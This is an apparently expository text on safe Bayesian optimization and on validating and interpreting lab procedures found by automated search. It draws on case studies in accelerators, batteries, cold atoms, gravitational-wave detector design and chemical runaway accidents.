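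Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with two numbers that an engineer may know. One is the largest possible measurement error, and the other is the fastest rate at which the limited quantity can change. Suppose that a setting gives a loss of 40%, the error is at most 2%, and the loss can rise by at most 5 percentage points for each 1% of the control's range. Then moving the control from that setting by up to $(100-42)/5=11.6\%$ of its range is safe. The surrogate still chooses among the safe settings, but its overconfidence can no longer enlarge that set. This method also fails if the assumed rate is too low, but a specialist can argue about a rate, using a simulation or a sensitivity test, much more easily than about a norm.

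Other recent methods estimate the missing quantity from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the proofs to more general kinds of noise. These results replace one assumption with a weaker one and still require a safe starting set.

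A different approach adjusts the caution by counting violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) explains the rule:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ broke the limit and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the violation rate the algorithm aims for, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The confidence bound widens as $\Delta$ rises. With $\alpha$ at 5%, 19 safe trials undo the effect of one violation. The rule can control the violation rate even when the model is wrong, so it suits limits that have mild consequences when broken. It is unsuitable where a single violation would be a disaster, because it widens the bound only after a violation has happened.

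### Limits that drift

A setting that was safe last month may not be safe today, because temperatures change and parts wear. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes two main remedies: including time in the surrogate, so that old measurements count for less, or discarding old data. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) applies the first remedy to the limits themselves. In the earlier example, a predicted loss of 60% with a standard deviation of 15% passed the rule. If the data age until the standard deviation reaches 20%, the bound rises to 100%, and the setting leaves the safe set until someone measures near it again.

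Starting a search from old data led it to settings that increased beam loss at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, adjusted seven radio-frequency settings to reduce the loss. They compared surrogates that started from simulations or from archived data covering one week, one month or three months. With simulations or a week of data, the highest reading was 5 or 6% above the starting loss, not much more than the measurement uncertainty. With a month or more, it was 13 to 23% above, because the outdated surrogate first sent the search in the wrong direction.

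Each step could change a phase by at most 0.05 degrees and an amplitude by at most 0.02%, and fixed outer bounds limited the total change. The small steps gave the search time to recover. After 50 trials, it switched to extremum seeking, which makes every control oscillate slightly at its own frequency and uses the loss readings to shift the controls, on average, toward lower loss. This method stores no old data that could skew the search. All six runs ended with roughly 25% less loss. Leon and colleagues had time for only one run of each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. They point out that the step limits and outer bounds were the only safety measures, and that regular use would need more.

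### Many parameters

Early safe methods checked every point on a grid, which becomes impossible with more than a few parameters. The line search at HIPA avoids the grid, as does a version of Fiedler and colleagues' method that searches continuously from many starting points. Their version suits moderately large problems.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a method that can judge safety by the optimistic end of the uncertainty range. Under such a rule with one standard deviation, a predicted loss of 110% with a standard deviation of 15% would pass, because the loss might be as low as 95%. The argument for this is that cautious methods explore very little of a large search space, and that in many applications a fair share of random settings are safe anyway. That may be reasonable for a robot that can fall onto a mat, but it is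 too risky for an accelerator. Because both kinds of method are called "safe", someone assessing a laboratory should ask which end of the range its software uses.

### Uses in chemistry and materials

As a chemical example of constrained optimization, Stricker and colleagues cite a simulated synthesis of modified buckminsterfullerene (a molecule of 60 carbon atoms) under limits known in advance. The examples of safe optimization are also mainly simulations, including a reactor that grows microorganisms with light and a model of an isotope separator in which a modified method reduced violations by about 80%. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and Chanona, 2025) compares several safe methods on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem in process engineering.

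Some limits in these studies concern product quality rather than danger. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) includes a flow-reactor problem with temperatures between 140 and 200 °C, in which a setting counts as unsafe when the reaction's selectivity is lower than its yield. Satisfying this limit is not evidence that a method can prevent hazards such as fires.

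Heat-releasing reactions are difficult for these methods because the danger rises unevenly. Suppose a reaction releases 2% of the heat that the cooling system can remove at 100 °C, and that this figure doubles with every 10 °C. At 120 °C it is only 8%, and fitting a surrogate to these readings would give a long length scale. The figure then reaches 64% at 150 °C and 128% at 160 °C. Modelling the logarithm of the heat helps, because constant doubling becomes a straight line. But if a second reaction starts at 140 °C, readings taken below that temperature contain no sign of it, and the surrogate cannot predict it from them with any length scale.

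## Testing a discovered procedure before relying on it

A search picks a procedure because it scored well, so the score tends to overstate how well the procedure works. A laboratory therefore needs fresh runs before it relies on the procedure. It makes sense to start with the quickest tests, since a procedure that fails them doesn't need a longer trial.

### Rerunning the winner

Suppose that a search tries 500 settings and measures each of them once, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Even if all 500 are equally good, the best reading will be about $3\sigma$ above the truth, because it is the luckiest of 500. With a true yield of 60% and noise of 2 percentage points, the search would end with a winner at about 66%. This error is called selection bias. If the laboratory averages $m$ runs of every setting, the expected overstatement is

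$$\frac{c_n\,\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 settings, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500.

Averaging five runs of every setting reduces the overstatement to about $1.4\sigma$, but it takes 2,500 runs. Rerunning only the winning setting five times takes far fewer runs, and the average of those five has no selection bias and a standard error of $0.45\sigma$. This average excludes the reading that made the setting win, because averaging that reading with four fresh ones would still leave an overstatement of about $0.6\sigma$.

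In a real search the settings differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores and the noise follow bell curves with standard deviations $s$ and $\sigma$, then on average a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of a setting's measured lead over the average setting is real, or half when $s$ equals $\sigma$. The runner-up may therefore be better than the winner, so it is worth rerunning the top ten settings five times each. Choosing the best of those ten reintroduces a bias of up to $0.7\sigma$, which a few more runs of the chosen setting will reveal.

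Selection bias cannot explain the rubidium-trap result. Even an overstatement of three times the measurement uncertainty would account for only 60 of the 435 units of optical depth gained.

Reruns correct only for luck, not for errors that the settings themselves cause.

### Alternating, blinded runs against the baseline

If a laboratory runs the baseline procedure in the morning and the discovered one in the afternoon, a drift in the apparatus can look like an improvement. Alternating the two removes most of this error. A steady drift cancels exactly if the order is baseline, discovered, discovered, baseline. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair also cancels the drift on average, and it prevents anyone from predicting which procedure comes next.

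Blinding means that the people who judge the runs don't know which procedure produced them. It matters even when an instrument takes the readings, because somebody usually decides which runs were faulty, and that person can easily be stricter with the baseline. The control computer can save the data under coded names until that person has finished. The rule for excluding a run should be written down before the comparison starts.

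The number of pairs of runs needed depends on the size of the discovered procedure's advantage. If the true advantage equals the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs, a test with ten pairs has about an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level. An advantage half as large requires about 34 pairs for the same chance of detection.

The baseline should also get as much tuning effort as the discovered procedure. Tranter and colleagues optimized smooth ramps before starting the machine search, which ran for about 700 trials. A stricter comparison would let the same optimizer spend 700 trials on smooth ramps alone. The remaining difference would then show how much the jagged shapes add beyond fresh tuning. This matters most when the baseline is old, because if the apparatus has drifted since it was last tuned, almost any new search will find an improvement.

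### Measuring the outcome by another method

The laboratory should then test both procedures with the second measurement that it held back from the search. In their survey of 28 automated workflows, Xu and colleagues record repeat testing and confirmation by a different physical assay as separate kinds of evidence, and do not count agreement with a computer benchmark as a different assay.

Different instruments should agree on the size of the gain as well as its direction. If the yield rises by 20% on one instrument and 5% on another, at least one of them has an error that depends on the settings, and the laboratory should find out which before it quotes either figure. At this stage it should also measure effects not included in the cost function, such as by-products, waste heat and wear. Even if two instruments agree, the agreement applies only to the conditions tested.

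### Disturbing the settings and the surroundings

Some procedures work well but operate close to a point beyond which a small change makes the result collapse or creates a hazard. Optimizers easily end up near such points, because the score may keep rising right up to them. Suppose a reaction's score rises by one point per degree, reaches 100 at 80 °C and drops to zero above that. If the real temperature varies around its set value with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a set value of 80 °C ruins half the runs. Reducing the set value to 77 °C lowers the score by three points and cuts failures to about one run in 740.

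To find such cliffs, an operator can move each setting up and down, first by the amount it normally varies and then by two or three times as much. One step up and one step down for each of 16 settings takes 32 runs. The rubidium trap has 63 settings, so it needs 126 runs, which take 21 minutes at ten seconds each. The operator should then test random combinations of small changes, because a slightly hot vessel and a slightly weak coolant flow may each be harmless until they occur together.

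The operator should test the surroundings in the same way, for example by changing the room temperature, the supply voltage, the batch of reagent and the pause between two steps, and by switching nearby equipment on and off. The tests should also include component failures, such as a pump that stops or a valve that sticks. If the outcome could be dangerous, the operator should run these tests on a few grams of material in a small, strong test cell, well away from the full-size apparatus.

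An accident in Florida shows what such a test can reveal. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a reactor explosion that killed four people and injured 32 while the company was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive. The investigators concluded that the reactor had probably lost cooling and that the company had not recognized that the reaction could run away. They then tested the recipe in a laboratory and, according to Claims Journal (2009), found that a second, unwanted reaction started to release heat above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly above the normal production temperature. The same test could have revealed this hazard before the first batch.

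### Counting failures

Once the procedure has survived these disturbances, the laboratory can count how often it fails in ordinary use. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

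After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Testers should decide in advance what counts as a failure, and they should include aborted runs, which are tempting to blame on the equipment.

A procedure with a 1% bound on its failure rate can still fail often if it is run many times. Before the explosion, T2 had completed 174 batches in four years, which by this formula bounds the rate of explosions at 1.7% per batch. At about 44 batches a year, that record was compatible with a roughly even chance of an explosion every year. The investigators also found several near misses in earlier production, and counting these as failures would have given the company a reason to stop much sooner.

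The formula also holds only if future runs resemble past ones. In *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the CSB investigated a 2024 explosion at a Kentucky plant that was making a caramel coloring it produced routinely. A vent valve failed in the closed position, and the rising heat and pressure accelerated the breakdown of a sugar ingredient. The pressure reached more than three times the reactor's permitted maximum, and the explosion killed two people. Preventing the explosion would have required an emergency relief system four times larger. Earlier batches made with a working valve, however many there were, did not test what would happen if the valve failed closed.

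### The battery fast-charging study

These tests are practical when a run takes seconds or hours. Fast-charging a battery until it wears out takes about 40 days, so a search that waits for the full test each time can take years. In 2020, researchers at Stanford and their partners shortened such a search by predicting results early, and ran the full test at the end.

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) wanted to charge a small commercial lithium-ion cell from empty to 80% in ten minutes and still give it a long life. The manufacturer had designed the cell to fast-charge in 17 minutes, and charging it faster greatly shortens its life. They sought to raise its cycle life, the number of charges and discharges before its capacity falls below 80% of the nominal value.

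Each candidate procedure had four main steps, and each step added 20% of the cell's capacity at a constant current. Battery researchers express current as a C rate, where 1C would fill the cell in one hour. The ten-minute limit therefore requires

$$\frac{0.2}{C_1}+\frac{0.2}{C_2}+\frac{0.2}{C_3}+\frac{0.2}{C_4}=\frac{1}{6}\ \text{hour},$$

so the first three currents determine the fourth. The permitted values allowed 224 combinations. The group's equipment could test 48 cells at a time, and running three cells of each candidate to the end of life would have taken about 560 days.

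The search stopped each test after 100 cycles, or about four days, and a statistical model estimated the cell's cycle life from those data. The model was a weighted sum of five features. Two described the cell's capacity in early cycles, and three described how its curve of voltage against discharged capacity changed between cycle 10 and cycle 100. That curve changes before the cell loses much capacity. The group fitted the weights to 41 cells that had already run to the end of life. The average error was about 10% in cross-validation, which tests the model on cells left out of the fit, and about 13% on a separate set of cells.

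The search began with 48 random procedures. After each round, a Gaussian process combined the predictions, and the software chose the 48 procedures with the highest optimistic estimates (the mean plus a multiple of the uncertainty). It halved that multiple every round to shift from exploring to exploiting. Four rounds took 16 days and used 192 cells. Four cells had contact problems and three gave predictions too uncertain to use, which left 185. The search never tested 117 of the 224 candidates.

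Surprisingly, the best procedures kept the current almost constant. Most published advice was to start with a high current and step it down, to stop metallic lithium from building up on the negative electrode.

About four months after the search, the group validated the results by testing nine procedures on five cells each until the cells reached the end of their lives. The search had ranked three of the procedures highest, four were adapted from published procedures, and two helped to cover the range of estimated lifetimes.

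| Currents in the four steps (C) | Origin | Cycle life estimated by the search | Measured cycle life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 5.2, 5.2, 4.16 | Search | 1,185 | 890 |
| 5.2, 5.2, 4.8, 4.16 | Search | 1,183 | 912 |
| 4.4, 5.6, 5.2, 4.25 | Search | 1,174 | 884 |
| 3.6, 6.0, 5.6, 4.76 | Published | 1,103 | 755 |
| 6.0, 5.6, 4.4, 3.83 | Range | 954 | 880 |
| 7.0, 4.8, 4.8, 3.65 | Published | 876 | 870 |
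| 8.0, 4.4, 4.4, 3.94 | Published | 818 | 702 |
| 8.0, 6.0, 4.8, 3.00 | Published | 775 | 584 |
| 8.0, 7.0, 5.2, 2.68 | Range | 648 | 496 |

The search ranked the nine procedures well, ordering 33 of the 36 possible pairs correctly, which gives the rank correlation of 0.83 that Attia and colleagues report. Its lifetime estimates were much less accurate. All nine were too high, by an average of 285 cycles for the three favorites and 148 for the other six. Selection bias probably contributed to the larger gap for the favorites, but it can't explain all of the overestimation, because the worst overestimate was for a published procedure.

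Part of the error came from the predictor. When the group applied it to the validation cells, it overestimated their lives by 145 cycles on average. In the supplement, Attia and colleagues attribute this to storage, since the cells had spent up to 20 months longer on the shelf than those in the older dataset. They say that storage lowers a cell's initial capacity and that this raises the predicted life. But with the weights listed in the same supplement, a lower initial capacity shortens the predicted life, so the cause is less certain than they suggest. Only the full-life test revealed the error, and without it the group would have claimed nearly 1,200 cycles for cells that lasted about 900.

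The data are too noisy to show that the search beat the best published procedure. The search's three top-ranked procedures averaged 895 cycles, 23% more than the average of 728 for the four published procedures. But the best published procedure averaged 870, only 25 cycles fewer than the top-ranked three. Identically treated cells in an earlier batch had varied with a standard deviation of 126 cycles, so the 25-cycle difference, which compares an average of 15 cells with an average of five, has a standard error of about 65 cycles.

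The tuning effort was unequal too. The people who designed the published procedures had mostly worked with other battery chemistries, and the group adapted their current ratios to the ten-minute limit without optimizing them for this cell. The validation does support the narrower but still valuable conclusion that 16 days of early predictions were enough to separate good procedures from bad ones. The final test brings the total to roughly eight weeks, still far below 560 days.

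### What later battery work confirmed and changed

Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions*, reexamined the dataset behind the early predictor. A model given only the charging settings, with no measurements of aging, predicted cycle life with an average error of 26.4%, compared with 41.2% for a model that always predicted the average. A predictor may therefore look good at detecting aging when it has partly learned to recognize the charging procedure. The 2020 predictor was less exposed to this because its features came from the discharge, which was the same for every cell. Geslin and colleagues also cite statistical work that calls for at least 9 to 13 repeats to capture the variation between identical cells, about twice as many as the 2020 validation used.

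Early prediction has since worked on very different batteries. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a system on public data from small cylindrical cells and applied it to 123 large industrial ones. It predicted their average cycle life with an error of 7.2%, using the first 50 cycles of about half of the cells. This supports the main idea of the 2020 study, but they defined the end of life as 90% of initial capacity, so the result is weaker evidence for cells that people intend to use down to 80%. Zhang, Han and Xiong (2023), in *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning*, avoided building a lifetime predictor by directly optimizing an early feature closely related to the end of life. The winning charging design still needs a full-life test, because the feature, like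 a predicted lifetime, is a proxy.

*Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, by Geslin, Xu and colleagues, compared the constant discharge currents common in laboratory tests with the varying currents of electric driving. Tests at constant current underestimated battery life by up to 38%. The 2020 study discharged every cell at a constant 4C, so its ranking may not hold for cells in a car.

Later experiments also tried procedures that the 2020 search could not have found. In *Extending battery lifetime by pulsed charging* (2026), pulsed currents caused substantially less capacity loss than a constant current. *Coulombic efficiency-driven optimization of health-aware charging protocols* (2026) used the share of charge that a cell returns on discharge as an early sign of aging. Under one resulting procedure, cells lasted about 11.5 times as long as under a standard charge at 3C. They also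 outlasted cells charged at the gentler standard rate of 2C, which is the more demanding comparison because a harsh baseline makes any improvement look large.

Early data can evidently rank charging procedures, but they are less reliable for predicting how long a battery will last. *Battery aging assessment* (Che, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliable cycle-life prediction as a central challenge, and two of its coauthors were also senior authors on the 2020 study.

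### Harms that appear late

Batteries also show how a short test can miss a large effect. A new cell's first charges, called formation, build a protective layer inside it. *Predicting the impact of formation protocols on battery lifetime immediately after manufacturing* (2022) compared fast formation with a baseline. At first, both groups lost capacity at nearly the same rate. After 250 cycles, all the cells began to fade quickly, but the fast-formed cells lasted more than 100 cycles longer. A test of 200 cycles would have shown almost no difference. The late effect favored the new procedure in this case, but a short test would miss late damage just as easily.

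*"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022) reviews the knee, the bend where slow fading turns into fast fading. In the fast-charging study, the knee came close to the end of life, so the capacity readings from the first 100 cycles showed little sign of it, and the predictor had to rely on changes in voltage. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) links growing curvature in the capacity record with accelerated aging and recommends attaching an uncertainty to any early prediction.

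Simulation can extend a short test, but only for the aging processes it includes. Chalmers' *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent* describes a reactive policy, a learned rule that adjusts the charging current to the battery's condition. The researchers used real cells to establish how the voltage limit should change as a battery ages, but evaluated the whole life cycle in simulation. The simulated 23% gain is a good reason to start a full-life test, but it doesn't replace one.

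In some experiments, a laboratory can make the score reflect delayed harm. Tranter and colleagues repeated the compression sequence twice a second during each measurement. A sequence that squeezed the atoms well but threw many of them out of the trap would have spoiled its later repetitions, so the optimizer had to avoid losing atoms. This works for harm that builds up within seconds. For slower harm, such as residue in a reactor or fatigue in a valve, it is better to inspect the parts before and after a long series of runs, and to do the same with the baseline for comparison.

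A laboratory that cannot wait for all its units to reach the end of life can keep a few well ahead of the rest. If ten cells start the new charging procedure six months before the others and run at the same pace, any knee will appear in them first, while there is still time to change the procedure for the others. Adding heat to speed up aging gives results sooner, but it may cause a different kind of damage from normal use.

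### Matching the tests to the stakes

A failed run in the rubidium trap does almost no harm. Rerunning the discovered procedure, comparing it with the baseline and disturbing its settings would take an hour or two, and 300 runs to put an upper limit on its failure rate would take another 50 minutes. There is little reason to skip any of these tests, but requiring a failure rate below one in a million would be unnecessary.

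A battery maker faces a harder choice, because running 300 cells to the end of life on 48 channels would take about nine months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many cells will use the procedure. In a laboratory with 50 cells, a failure rate of 1% would probably ruin one cell at most, and a dozen full-life tests may be enough. In a fleet with a million cells, the same rate would ruin 10,000, so the longer test is worth the time.

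When people could die, clean runs alone can never provide enough evidence, so the laboratory has to combine them with other kinds. Showing that the accident rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs. If 300 clean runs put the overheating rate at no more than 1%, and an independent cutout fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed, the vessel should overheat with no working cutout in at most about one run in 10,000. Showing this with clean runs alone would take 30,000 of them. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if nothing can cause both failures at once and the cutout can stop every kind of overheating. At T2, a single fault could disable the cooling, and the relief system could not cope with a runaway reaction, so the company had no effective safeguard whose failure rate it could include in the calculation.

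## Working out why a discovered procedure works

Tests show that a procedure works under the conditions tested. An explanation can also show where it will stop working and which of its features another laboratory needs to copy. Some methods of finding an explanation only replot data the search has already collected, while others require a new experiment. It makes sense to start with replotting, which takes less work and reduces the number of features that new experiments have to examine.

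### Finding the settings that matter

The search has already fitted a surrogate model, so a first look at the settings takes only computing time. Operators hold all but one setting at their best values, vary the remaining one across its range and plot the predicted score. When Wigley and colleagues drew these curves for their seven-parameter condensate search, the curves for the ends of two ramps had deep valleys, and the curve for the unconnected dummy parameter was flat.

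The dummy parameter, which has no real effect, is a check on the method, because a surrogate fitted to a few noisy runs tends to give every parameter some apparent effect. If a dummy seems to change the score by 2%, a real parameter's apparent effect of 2% is no evidence that it matters. Several dummies are better than one, since a single dummy may appear to have no effect by chance, but each one slows the search.

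Investigators should confirm the plots with real runs, and the disturbance tests described earlier already provide many of these runs. The changes to the settings must be large enough to change the score measurably. At an optimum inside the permitted range, the score has zero slope in every direction, so a tiny change makes every setting look unimportant.

Varying one setting at a time can miss settings that work only in combination. Sobol indices deal with this by dividing up the variance of the score $y$ over the whole range of settings:

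$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[y\mid x_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)},\qquad T_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[y\mid \text{all settings except } x_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

$S_i$ is the share of the variance in the score that setting $i$ explains by itself, and $T_i$ also includes the share it explains in combination with other settings. Suppose the score is the product of two settings, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Knowing only one of them doesn't help to predict the score, so $S_i$ is 0 for both. $T_i$ is 1 for both because all the variance comes from their combination, so neither can be ignored.

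In *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission*, Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern from a self-driving optics laboratory at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. They wanted to steer the light from a chip covered with tiny resonators, which normally emits in many directions, like an LED. Projecting a laser pattern onto the chip changes how it bends light at each point, and the right pattern directs more of the emission toward a chosen angle. Each laser pattern was a curve of 3,840 points, far too many to search directly, so a neural network generated the curves from four numbers and the optimizer searched over those four numbers instead.

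The four numbers had no obvious physical meaning. The group generated 10,000 curves and compared the numbers with properties of each curve, such as slope and curvature. No single number was strongly linked to curvature, but combinations of them were. An operator who checked the numbers only one at a time would have missed curvature, the property that mattered most for understanding the patterns.

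### Removing features one at a time

The next method is to return one feature at a time to its baseline value, which also removes features that the search included by chance. If the score falls, the optimizer should retune the remaining settings before anyone concludes that the feature is essential, because the search tuned those settings to work with it. Two features may also do the same job, in which case a laboratory can remove either one without lowering the score, but not both.

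Another way to simplify is to restrict the search from the start. *Deciphering optimal control fields*, a conference abstract from 2010, describes an experiment that used shaped laser pulses to make carbon dioxide molecules bend. The researchers first searched among pulses with a few features they could easily connect to the molecule's motion. They then repeated the search without that restriction and used the simple result to interpret the complicated one.

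Simplifying some very strange detector designs made them understandable. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO sends laser light along two perpendicular four-kilometer arms to detect tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better layouts in simulation. They started from a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, whose smallest version had up to 187 adjustable parameters. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, they had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors.

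The baseline was demanding because the group had first optimized more than 50 of Voyager's own parameters for each frequency range. The best designs improved on its sensitivity by a maximum of 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the range.

Adhikari described the early designs as "just a mess" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. To clean them up, the group worked as follows:

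1. Software set the transmission of each mirror or beam splitter to its maximum or minimum. If the sensitivity hardly changed, it kept the new value. It tested the spaces between components in the same way, and most of the lasers turned out to be unnecessary.
2. The group replaced complicated parts with simpler equivalents. For example, some pairs of mirrors only shifted the phase of the light, which a single mirror could do.
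3. The optimizer retuned the remaining parameters.

According to Quanta Magazine, it took months to understand how the all-purpose design worked. The design sends its signal through an additional three-kilometer cavity, where light bounces between mirrors before reaching the detector. Krenn and colleagues connected this with variational readout, a known proposal for reducing quantum noise. The theory was decades old, but nobody had pursued it experimentally.

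The design for detecting supernovae includes two mirrors that weigh only ten grams, light enough for the laser beam to push them. The group suspected that this motion amplified the signal. They tested this in simulation, more cleanly than any real laboratory could, by giving every mirror infinite mass and changing nothing else. Comparing the two versions showed that the motion amplified the signal about a thousandfold but the noise only slightly.

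Simplifying a design can also remove some of what needed explaining. The group simplified a third design until they could understand it, which halved its sensitivity. They can explain the simpler detector, but not everything that made the original twice as sensitive.

All these results come from simulations, which can omit effects that a real detector would face. For example, the group found that heat-driven noise in the mirror coatings of some simplified designs was too high. They then raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized the designs again. The group explained three designs in detail, but many of the tricks in the collection are still "completely alien" to them, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

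### The 575-millisecond condensate

Researchers can learn what each part of a procedure accomplishes by stopping it partway on a real apparatus and measuring the sample. Vendeiro, Ramette and colleagues did this at MIT (*Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation*, 2022) with a sequence that turned a room-temperature rubidium gas into a condensate in 575 milliseconds, the fastest such sequence they knew of.

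After a magneto-optical trap has collected the atoms, two crossed laser beams hold them while Raman cooling removes most of their remaining energy. In Raman cooling, one beam moves only atoms of a chosen velocity into a different internal state, and another returns them to the original state, scattering light that carries entropy away. The optimizer controlled the powers of the two trapping beams and the two cooling beams, as well as a magnetic field. Each control followed a series of linear ramps, and the optimizer chose their end points.

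The group added 100-millisecond stages of Raman cooling one by one and had M-LOOP optimize each. After five stages, the optimizer tended to turn the cooling off, so they added up to six stages of evaporation. They then shortened the sequence until it produced only a small, impure condensate, and optimized all 42 cooling and evaporation parameters together. They repeated these two steps until further shortening failed. A typical search tested about 1,000 sets of parameters over several hours.

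The figure of 55 parameters comes from another attempt, in which the researchers divided the sequence into ten stages and optimized everything from scratch. The resulting sequence also produced a condensate, but it took 650 milliseconds.

**Efficiency.** The fast sequence ended with 3,700 atoms, of which 2,800 were in the condensate. To judge how well it cooled them, the group used phase-space density, roughly the number of atoms in a cube whose side is one atom's quantum wavelength. A condensate forms when this number is around 1. The cooling efficiency

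$$\gamma=-\frac{d\log(\text{phase-space density})}{d\log N}$$

compares the gain in density with the loss of atoms, where $N$ is the number remaining. Extensive manual tuning under similar conditions had reached an efficiency of 7 in a three-second sequence. The optimizer reached 16. If the phase-space density rises a thousandfold, an efficiency of 7 leaves 37% of the atoms and an efficiency of 16 leaves 65%. The machine's sequence was both faster and less wasteful, although the final search had aimed for speed.

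**Strategies.** The control ramps go up and down for no obvious reason, but the phase-space density rises smoothly during the cooling. Vendeiro and colleagues measured the number and temperature of the atoms along the way, worked out how often they collided, and compared this with how fast they oscillated in the trap. Cooling can't proceed faster than the slower of these two rates. The comparison, together with the ramps, revealed several strategies:

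- At the end of the first trapping stage, the optimizer had found gray molasses, a known cooling method that leaves atoms in states where they absorb little light. It loaded about as many atoms as the previous method, ten times faster.
- At first, collisions were too rare, so the sequence used strong Raman cooling to make the gas denser. After about 225 milliseconds, the collision rate approached the slowest oscillation in the trap. More collisions would no longer speed up the cooling, but light would make colliding atoms escape, and the sequence reduced the cooling light.
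- The vertical trapping beam stayed weak early on, which avoided a dense spot where atoms would be lost. It became stronger later to gather atoms for evaporation.
- Raman cooling stopped when the gas was too cold for it to work well. During the final evaporation, the trap held the atoms about equally tightly in every direction, which helped them share energy quickly.

These strategies are all familiar physics, which makes the explanation plausible, but it comes from inspecting one successful sequence. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the search with half as many atoms. The atoms would collide less often, so if the explanation is right, the new search should find a sequence that reduces the cooling light later.

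The calculated rates also assume that the atoms have had time to share their energy evenly. After about 440 milliseconds, the vertical beam changes too quickly for that, and the calculated phase-space density rises above 1 before a condensate appears. This problem doesn't affect the efficiency of 16, because that figure covers only the earlier cooling.

**The cost function.** Some features of a procedure follow from what the score rewarded. The group used

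$$C\propto -f\,OD^3N^{\alpha-9/5},$$

where $OD$ is the highest optical depth in the image and $f$ suppresses readings with too few atoms to measure. Theory predicts that the optical depth of a pure, expanding condensate grows as $N^{3/5}$. The powers then cancel to leave a score of $N^\alpha$, so any positive $\alpha$ rewards a larger condensate. For a warm cloud at temperature $T$, the optical depth grows as $N/T$, and the score becomes $N^{\alpha+6/5}/T^3$.

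The exponent $\alpha$ therefore sets how many atoms are worth losing for a colder gas. At $\alpha=-0.2$, halving the temperature of a warm cloud improves the score even if it loses up to 87% of the atoms. At $\alpha=0.5$, the limit is about 70%. As expected, sequences optimized with a larger exponent ended with more atoms but a warmer gas and a smaller condensed share. Anyone trying to explain why the sequence discards atoms needs to know that the group chose 0.5 as a compromise.

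The group suggested that the odd shapes may arise because the cost function has many local minima and the search can settle in any of them. Comparing independent solutions supports this. Searches that started from the same settings but used different exponents produced similar ramps. The 650-millisecond sequence used the same exponent as the fastest one, but its ramps looked very different and lacked, for example, the sudden rise and fall in vertical beam power near the end.

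That jump is therefore unnecessary for making a condensate, though it may account for part of the 75-millisecond difference. The sequences also divided time into stages differently, so the comparison is not strict. Removing the jump from the fast sequence and retuning the rest would show whether it helps. In general, a feature that appears in ten independent solutions is a better candidate for a mechanism than one that appears in two.

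### Fitting a simpler rule

When successful solutions share a pattern, a short formula may be able to replace them. At Sandia, the best patterns for different angles all looked like a parabola plus a straight line:

$$y=ax^2+bx.$$

In optics, the parabola is the profile of a lens, and the straight line is the profile of a grating, which deflects light. Researchers had previously steered this kind of emission with gratings alone. Desai and colleagues then bypassed the neural network, projected lens-and-grating patterns with many values of $a$ and $b$, and confirmed that certain combinations directed the light well. This check matters because a formula that only describes patterns that already worked may fail when used to make new ones.

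The discovered patterns sent an average of 2.2 times as much of the light toward the chosen angle as gratings alone did, and 3.77 times as much at the best angle. The highest share is 77% in the preprint's abstract but 67% in its text. The 300 experiments took about five hours, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control*.

The laboratory also had software to write the rule, called an equation learner. It is a neural network whose units compute simple operations such as squares, sines and products. Training removes more than 90% of the connections, leaving few enough to write as a short equation for the directed light in terms of $a$ and $b$. *AutoSciLab* (2024), which describes a related version of the system, reports first testing the learner on a problem with a known answer, how magnetization varies with temperature in a model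 magnet. A laboratory should insist on such a test, just as it should include a dummy parameter. Like a surrogate model, even a correct equation of this kind is not a derivation of the result from the physics of the chip.
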